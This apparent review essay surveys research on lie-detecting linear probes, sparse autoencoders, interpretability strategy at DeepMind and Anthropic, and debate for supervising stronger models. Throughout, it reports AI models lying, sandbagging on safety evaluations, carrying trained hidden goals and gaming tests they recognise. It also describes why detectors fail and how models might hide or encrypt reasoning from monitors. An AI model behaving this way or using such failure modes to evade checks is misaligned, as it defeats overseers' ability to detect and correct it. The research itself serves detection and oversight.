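Researchers then returned to supervised probes with a different kind of label. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B each factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They trained a probe to tell which instruction the model had been given. They left out the last five tokens of each sentence, so an example might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes it true or false. Because the label is the instruction, researchers don't have to decide what the model believes.

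They tested the probe on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, where guessing gives 0.5. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The team still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports scores above 99% for an even simpler probe, built from the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". But Anthropic had trained those models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, so they may have been reacting by reflex rather than deceiving anyone.

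Broader tests gave worse results. In 2025 Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest answers generated by four open-weight models, split into seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that probes trained on pairs of instructions performed close to chance on most of the datasets, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. The hardest dataset contains hazardous questions that the model has been shown to know the answers to, and the lies are usually denials of that knowledge. The probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12 there, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it couldn't detect these denials either.

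Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried to fix this with other kinds of probe, a deeper layer and more varied lies in the training data. On a Mistral model, five kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on the denials at both layers. Training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together did not give the best result on any dataset. But a probe trained on half of the denials dataset and tested on the other half scored about 0.95, so the activations did separate the lies from the honest answers, though perhaps partly by topic or wording.

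Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, examined whether a single probe could cover every kind of deception. They used Gemma 2 9B and ten datasets, and wrote new pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and evasion, along with other variations.

| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Instructions of Goldowsky-Dill et al. | 0.689 |
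| Best single alternative | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the researchers picked each probe by its test score. In a fairer check, they generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. They advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for that.

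In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson and asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. They suspect that the probe may have learned to flag the truth as deceptive wherever the role calls for a lie.

A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 18.9% at 1%. The transcripts came from Gemini, but the activations came from another model that processed them afterwards, so the probe can't have been measuring Gemini's beliefs. It may still be useful for auditing transcripts.

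### Role-play and the confounder tests

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined what the earlier probes respond to by having three models play characters who deny basic facts. Of the 15 characters, five are real-world types, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five are fictional, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses.

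The team counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently answers as an assistant, even if the model is playing a character who would believe the answer. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user receives the same false information either way.

On Llama, most of the eight earlier probes separated the two sets of answers well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every lie followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and every honest answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore put both answers after the character's prompt. The AUROC of the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill et al.'s honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. For another probe, which reads the activations when the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", it fell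 from 0.901 to 0.328.

When a model is prompted to play a flat-earther, a true answer is also unlikely and disobeys the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests to separate truth from such confounders. The compliance test sets truth against obedience. In one example, the system prompt requires a single integer in square brackets, and the user asks for 7 + 6. The researchers then insert either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so a probe can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones by bracket shape alone. The test has 200 correct answers and 200 wrong ones. A probe that tracks truth would rank every correct answer as more honest than every wrong one and score 1, while a probe that tracks obedience would reverse the ranking and score 0.

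The likelihood test uses a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most of the earlier replies are wrong, so another wrong answer is more likely than a right one. The persona-belief test uses a character, such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves open whether the reply should agree with her.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama for four of the earlier types of probe and for a new one that the team trained.

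| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
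| Plain facts, affirmed and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Plain facts and orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests on Llama. Only one scored above chance on compliance, and it ranked every pair in the wrong order on persona belief. Anthropic's simple yes-or-no design, which had detected the triggered models well, scored 0.549 on the role-play answers and 0.046 on compliance.

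The new probe is an ordinary linear probe trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. The researchers added questions that come with an instruction such as "No matter the question, always answer with No." When the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, the obedient answer "No" is labeled "deceptive" and the disobedient answer "Yes" is labeled "honest". The obedient answer is far more likely, so the true answer in these examples is also the less likely one.

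The perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because the team designed this training data around the confounders. The role-play result is better evidence, since none of the 15 characters appeared in the training data. When the researchers added the orders but no new topic, the score after the character's prompt rose from 0.885 to 0.975, so the orders caused the improvement. The probe also averaged at least 0.900 on both Gemma models. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3.

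Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with scores of at least 0.990, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

The results also don't show whether the new probe detects lies or only false statements. The researchers trained the probe on plain facts and kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so the model's beliefs match the truth throughout the data. A very good truth classifier would score just as well. To tell the two apart, someone would have to test the probe on questions where the model is sincerely mistaken.

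### Denials of knowledge

A model that replies "I do not know the answer" is lying only if it does know, so checking facts about the world doesn't help. To study these denials, Al Zami and colleagues began with a direction from role-play, calculated as the model's average activation while playing deceptive characters minus its average while playing honest ones. They added characters who deny knowledge they have and others who are honest about what they know. On Llama, the resulting direction averaged 0.916 when tested across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others.

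On the dataset of denials, however, wording alone is enough to identify most of the lies. Of the 139 lies from Llama, 125 deny knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. A rule that flags every such denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. When the researchers kept only replies worded exactly "I do not know the answer." (78 lies and 112 honest denials), their direction scored 0.721, while directions chosen at random reached 0.733.

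They then built a direction for knowledge from 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can. They put the same denial after each question and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. On identically worded denials, this direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, both above the random range. It scored barely above that range on Qwen and inside it on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The evidence that the direction measures knowledge is weak, because a text classifier can tell the two groups of questions apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question.

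The team also found that the choice of layer explains some of the earlier failure. A probe trained in the standard way scored 0.109 on Llama's denials at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. But the layer-40 probe still detected none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, and Moustafa and colleagues had seen no improvement from using a deeper layer in Mistral. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared detected half of the lies on any model.

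### Faulty training data or no stable belief

These failures have two main explanations. The training data may be at fault, because truth correlates with obedience, likelihood or wording in most examples, and a probe learns the mixture. If so, better data should help, as it did for Kale and Vishwanath's prompt-injection probes. Alternatively, a model may have no single stable belief for a probe to detect. In that case, a probe that follows the flat-earther's view is not mistaken, because there is no other view to detect while the model plays that role.

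*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides evidence for the first explanation. They trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on deliberate underperformance, where it scored only 0.606. When they trained it on the same examples but limited it to about 14 of the 100 main directions in which the training activations vary, it scored about 0.83. They needed labelled test examples to choose those directions, so this isn't a usable detector. But it shows that the training data contained a signal that carries over, and that an ordinary probe mixed it with others that don't. When a language model chose the directions from their descriptions alone, the score rose to only 0.662, though this method did much better on reports about insider trading.

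Von Klinski and colleagues cite work that supports the other explanation. It found that the activations associated with truth depended on context and shifted greatly over a long conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues' own tests cover only single exchanges. In addition, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to lie and checked that each held the belief it denied. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues also found that most earlier models trained to lie had not clearly held the belief in question, so some tests may have penalised detectors for not flagging statements that were not lies.

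The role-play results count against the strong version of this second explanation. While Llama plays a flat-earther, a linear probe can still pick out from its activations the answer it would give as an assistant. The training-data explanation also led researchers to a specific change that worked, whereas the idea of unstable beliefs has not yet produced a better detector. Faulty training data is therefore the more convincing explanation for short exchanges about simple facts.

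Nobody has shown that the same repair works for long conversations or for models trained to lie, so the argument is less convincing there. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the usual arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, and treat whether they do as a largely empirical matter. A team can investigate this before training another probe by asking a model the same question in many harmless contexts. If the answers vary, the team has no label for what the model believes, so a probe's failure on that question is not evidence against probes.

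## Sparse autoencoders and the goal of fully explaining a model

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a property and label examples of it, so probes can't reveal a problem that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a network that learns a large dictionary and how to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from it. Researchers hoped that each item would match one concept in the model, so that they could list the concepts behind any answer.

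SAEs were central to the more ambitious project of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, much as a programmer might recover the source code of a compiled program. Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized SAE research in March 2025 and by December had dropped complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

### How an SAE works

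Many neurons in a language model seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which made models hard to study neuron by neuron. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern spread over many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this does little harm if only a few concepts are active at once.

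An SAE tries to recover these directions in two steps:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one layer. The first step turns it into a much longer list z, in which the function f sets most entries to zero. Each entry is the strength of one dictionary item, called a feature. The second step multiplies each feature's direction (a column of W_dec) by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂ of the original activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss as

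L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

E is the average over the training data. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant λ, which penalises the SAE for using many features. Suppose a layer has two activations, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 units of the third alone, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature. In a typical SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, x has 2,304 entries and z has 73,728.

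To find out what a feature means, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly. They can also have a language model describe the feature, then use the description to predict how strongly other passages will activate it. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in a small model, and researchers soon built SAEs for much larger ones, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) presented superposition as the challenge researchers had to resolve before pursuing the field's larger aims.

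Nobody knows which concepts a real model uses, so researchers had no correct dictionary to compare with theirs. They mostly judged an SAE by how accurately it rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that the usual way of reporting this accuracy hid how bad the reconstructions were. If a researcher replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

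### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems, such as detecting a model that only pretends to be aligned, SAEs should already make possible something that simpler methods did not.

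They expected SAEs to have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it can use every activation, so it may pick up many small accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should be less likely to do this if each feature matches a real concept.

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts, including one that casts the model as a character in a television show. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones that only ask how many words a harmful request contains. The 3,850 prompts in the unfamiliar test set came from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless variations, such as a request to repeat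 the text in capitals.

The dense probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples well. A probe on about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The researchers then checked whether their SAEs were to blame. They had trained the SAEs on ordinary text, without the model's own conversations, so the SAEs might lack concepts that matter in chat. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training SAEs from scratch on conversations worked no better, and neither did several variations on the fine-tuning.

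They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions to measure how much relevant information survived. On familiar prompts, the AUROC was only about 0.002 lower than with the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning. The SAE had therefore discarded information that was useful mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE may also have learned the concepts badly or missed some, which better training could fix. Or the dictionary may contain features for accidental differences as well as real ones, so limiting a probe to a few features would not favor the real ones. They guessed that several of these were true at once. They also became less sure that an ideal SAE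 should beat a linear probe on such a task.

### Why DeepMind changed course

Smith and colleagues found their result disheartening but did not think it justified a change of direction by itself, since SAEs might be unsuited to this task and still work on others. They changed course because other groups had reported similar failures at about the same time.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. Because a researcher who tries many SAE probes on each task will find some that win by luck, they simulated someone who picks whichever method does best on validation data. They then measured how much this person gains from adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and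 did slightly worse on average than without SAEs.

The group expected SAEs to help more when the data was poor. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any setting. The SAE probes often did worse than ordinary linear probes on eight tasks with a distribution shift.

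In one of those eight tasks, probes were trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested in a different language. The SAE probe used eight features, including one that responded to mentions of living rooms and another that responded to materials for scientific experiments. When the group kept only the feature that a language model rated most relevant, the AUROC on the shifted data rose by 0.024. Doing the same on a second task raised it by 0.052, while a third task seemed to need all eight features. So accidental features in the dictionary explain some of the failures but not all.

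SAEs also did poorly at other jobs. Farrell and colleagues had tried to make a model forget knowledge about biological weapons by fixing the related features at set values, but this worked less well than simpler methods. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of steering a model's output towards a chosen concept and found that simpler methods, including plain prompting, worked better than SAEs.

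Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, researchers could more easily name important tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods, though they did not treat any one of these failures as strong evidence. The few clear successes mostly involved narrow or contrived cases, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (short patterns for searching text). The team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs.

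The failures were not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies, which used the same Gemma model, mostly at the same layer, and SAEs from the same public collection. A flaw in that collection could have affected both. However, Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced their main results on a Llama model with different SAEs, and the work on steering and forgetting tested different uses of SAEs. Together, the four failures were therefore stronger evidence than DeepMind's experiment alone, but weaker than four independent failures would have been.

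DeepMind's decision was also easy to reverse. The team kept SAEs as a tool, encouraged others to study their limitations, and said it might return if someone made progress on the main problems. It was cautious because, it said, fundamental flaws and fixable ones are extremely hard to tell apart. One known flaw is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on cases where a more specific feature activates instead. Shortly before the announcement, Matryoshka SAEs, which make a small change to the loss, seemed to have reduced this problem substantially.

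### Tests with known features and random parts

Korznikov and colleagues addressed the same uncertainty by building data whose correct dictionary they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and average number of active features, which are better conditions than anyone has with a real model.

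They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 when the SAE rebuilds every activation perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always outputting the average activation. In the simplest version, where every direction was equally likely to be active, three types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the true directions. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

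In a more realistic version, some directions were active far more often than others. All four types then had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. This bias towards frequent features is a serious weakness for safety work, where a researcher may be looking for something a model rarely does.

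These results suggest that some of the problems are fixable, because changing the design raised recovery from almost zero to almost complete in the simple version. But the loss is also part of the problem, because an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong dictionary. Years of work on better reconstruction may therefore not have brought anyone closer to the right one. Matryoshka, the design that had given DeepMind some hope, was one of the three that did badly. The test assumes that superposition is true and that concepts point in random directions, so the percentages may not carry over to real models.

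For real models, the group used the same logic as the randomization tests for saliency maps. They made SAEs in which part of the network stayed random, and checked whether the standard measures could distinguish them from fully trained SAEs. One version had fixed random directions for its features. Another had a random encoder, which largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

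| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are small, so a good score on these measures is poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's concepts. But each version still learned something, so the comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction, which is large given that two random directions in a space of 2,304 activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The third version, which came close to trained SAEs on reconstruction and descriptions, could therefore have learned a good deal.

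Smith and colleagues noticed a different problem with description scores. Researchers usually average these scores over all features, so a feature that is active on one word in a million counts as much as one that is active on every tenth word. An SAE could get an excellent average from thousands of rare, simple features while a few frequent, incomprehensible ones accounted for most of the reconstruction. The team recommends also weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

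### Where SAEs have helped

SAEs have done better at finding things that researchers were not looking for. In an early version of DeepMind's test, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks. The researchers then realised that all the questions in their data came from the harmless collection, which they doubt they would have noticed with linear probes alone. They removed such differences before the final comparison, so the SAE helped to improve the linear probe, which still outperformed it.

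Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find faults in datasets. In a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature predicted grammaticality about as well as the official labels, because many of the labels were wrong. But they could also find such faults with simpler methods, such as running a linear probe over a large amount of ordinary text and reading the passages it scores highest.

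SAEs play a more important role in auditing. Anthropic ran an exercise in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. The goal was to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. After an open-ended search, the teams were given one of 52 behaviours the model had learned, and the teams had to explain what caused it.

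Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, count extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. They also credit SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing, and that models sometimes plan ahead without writing the plan down. They consider SAEs powerful when researchers don't yet know what to look for, but think researchers who do know are better off building a dataset for their specific question.

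This division fits most of the evidence. The failed tests used tasks that researchers had already defined, so they could use labels to fit a simpler method directly to each task. DeepMind's experiment was still a fair test of the original hope, since a dictionary of a model's real concepts should have made such tasks easier. Other researchers continue to develop SAEs for exploration. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new version, the turn-averaged SAE.

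### The retreat from complete reverse-engineering

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the March results, announced a broader change of aim. The DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts from a safety problem, measures progress on a task that today's models can perform, and tries the simplest method first.

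Their main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to counteract this. In its simplest form, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in the relevant respect, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and then removes the difference while the model works:

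v = h(prompt that suggests a test) − h(prompt that does not)

h′ = h − c · v

Here h is the list of activations and c sets the strength of the change. With such a vector applied, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in about 8% of cases. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to be sure this removes awareness of the test and does nothing else, so 8% is a rough estimate. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of prompts. SAEs did not do better, although researchers had worked on them for years, partly to find cleaner directions for uses like this.

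The DeepMind team gave two kinds of reason for its change, one of which was disappointment with its progress. It had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstructions and felt that it had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations understandable. The remaining reconstruction error showed no sign of going away. Also, when a researcher removes one part of a model, other parts make up for the loss, which makes it hard to find out what the removed part did.

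The other reason was that AI had changed. Models now show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising tests or exploiting flaws in how they are scored. Researchers can also train a model to have a known hidden goal and then check whether a method finds it. But the most important behaviours involve large models, long written reasoning and tool use, which most existing interpretability methods handle badly. Nanda and colleagues now think the strongest argument for the new approach is that it is useful. They describe complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and do not call for others to abandon it.

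Anthropic's reasons had more to do with new needs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had long been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now focuses on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of detail.

The team wants to investigate real incidents in which AI systems have attacked computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. It also expects models' written reasoning to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If developers can learn less from what a model writes, they need to learn more from its activations.

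Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so failure played some part at Anthropic as well. Its influence is hard to separate from that of the team's new needs. A full explanation of a model would be ideal for investigating an incident, so if the old programme had been close to providing one, the incidents would have been a reason to speed it up. The new needs explain why Anthropic's team wanted results within 18 months, and slow progress explains why it did not expect them from complete reverse-engineering. Failure had more influence at DeepMind, because the team had tested its own main method on practical tasks and found that it did worse than the alternatives.

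### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's team has had more success with translating activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

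The method keeps the basic idea of an SAE, which is to force activations through a form people can understand and check the result by reconstructing the activations from it. It replaces the list of active features with text. One of its lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni, had also led the comparison on 113 tasks. The 1997 redesign of recurrent networks similarly kept the core idea and changed the method.

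Anthropic used these translations when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with access to the translations than without it.

The weakness that Korznikov and colleagues found in SAEs could also affect this method. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

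### The case for the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to the pragmatic turn in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. Someone with a proper debugger may discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects this difference to matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is scheming or that it is not.

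Gao's other main argument is that if nobody knows why a fix works, it may stop working without warning when the next model differs from the last. A researcher who does know why has a better chance of predicting when the fix will fail. The Sonnet 4.5 episode partly supports this, because Anthropic's tests had worked on earlier models and then stopped measuring alignment. But researchers noticed the problem and reduced it without understanding the model in depth.

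Nanda and colleagues think researchers should judge ambitious work, like any other, by its results on practical tasks. Gao prefers to measure the quality of the explanations. One way to do this is to replace a model's activations with values predicted from the explanations and check whether the model still works as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of this test, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them stricter over time. SAEs are a long way from passing. Bushnaq estimates that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction makes the model much worse, even before anyone tries to explain the features.

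Gao offers recent progress as a reason to continue. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out other large parts of the model. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They did this by training new models with far fewer connections, so the comparison is not quite fair. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on the large models that companies use. Gao's next target is a fully understandable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

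One reader of the essay objected that full understanding is unattainable in principle, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The reader also questioned why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to get more reliable answers than before.

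Another reader defended Gao by arguing that pragmatic methods are limited because training a model against a detector also gives the model an incentive to hide what the detector looks for. A researcher who understands the cause of a problem can instead correct it at the source. A third reader added that a capable model might encrypt its thoughts, so monitoring it would reveal nothing. Today's experiments can't settle these arguments, since they are about future models. Still, the arguments are a reason to keep some people on the ambitious project even if pragmatic work is more useful now.

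A more radical defence holds that SAEs failed because they were solving the wrong problem. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers, including its author, Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known example was an image model in which a concept for cars seemed to be hidden among neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who helped find this example, now says that no later part of the network recovers the car from those neurons, so the concept was not hidden there.

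The same essay reports that most neurons in modern models are understandable once researchers use better tools. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI put the share of understandable neurons in an earlier model at about 1.7%, even by its most generous measure.

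Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a sympathetic critique, cites another Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. It also points out that outsiders can't check whether the findings apply to leading companies' models, because the designs of those models are secret.

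If Cammarata is right, the failures of SAEs are weak evidence about whether a full explanation is possible, because researchers could study the neurons directly. The failures would count against superposition, an auxiliary assumption, and against SAEs as the tool for undoing it. But the estimate for Qwen3-32B measures whether someone can describe what a neuron does, and SAE features also did well on such measures, as did Korznikov and colleagues' partly random ones. A harder test would be to adapt the one DeepMind gave SAEs and check whether a detector built from a few neurons can match a linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

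## Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which one wins based on their arguments. Unlike probes and SAEs, debate does not need access to a model's activations. It is a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Developers train today's models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings are of little use once people cannot recognise a wrong answer.

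Two experiments in 2022 found that debate did not help people answer hard questions. Later experiments did find a benefit, though mostly under different conditions. Debate also faces the objection in principle that a dishonest debater may be able to hide a flaw so well that neither side can find it, and success on easy questions cannot rule this out.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to play the following game:

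1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the debate and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.

Debate is a zero-sum game between two agents. The debates are mainly for training, so a user can later ask for an answer without a debate.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a list of everything relevant to the choice, because each agent picks the reply that most weakens the other's case. A short debate can therefore stand in for a huge number of possible arguments.

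The method depends on the assumption that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that lies will usually lose, and training should make both agents honest. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others.

They also give a mathematical reason for optimism. Suppose the judge is a program H that runs quickly, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If an agent supplies a solution for H to check, it can handle the larger class NP. When two agents take turns, the question q has the answer "yes" if

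∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever reply x₁ Bob gives, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until the last turn, after which the judge accepts. With enough turns, debates of this form cover PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes.

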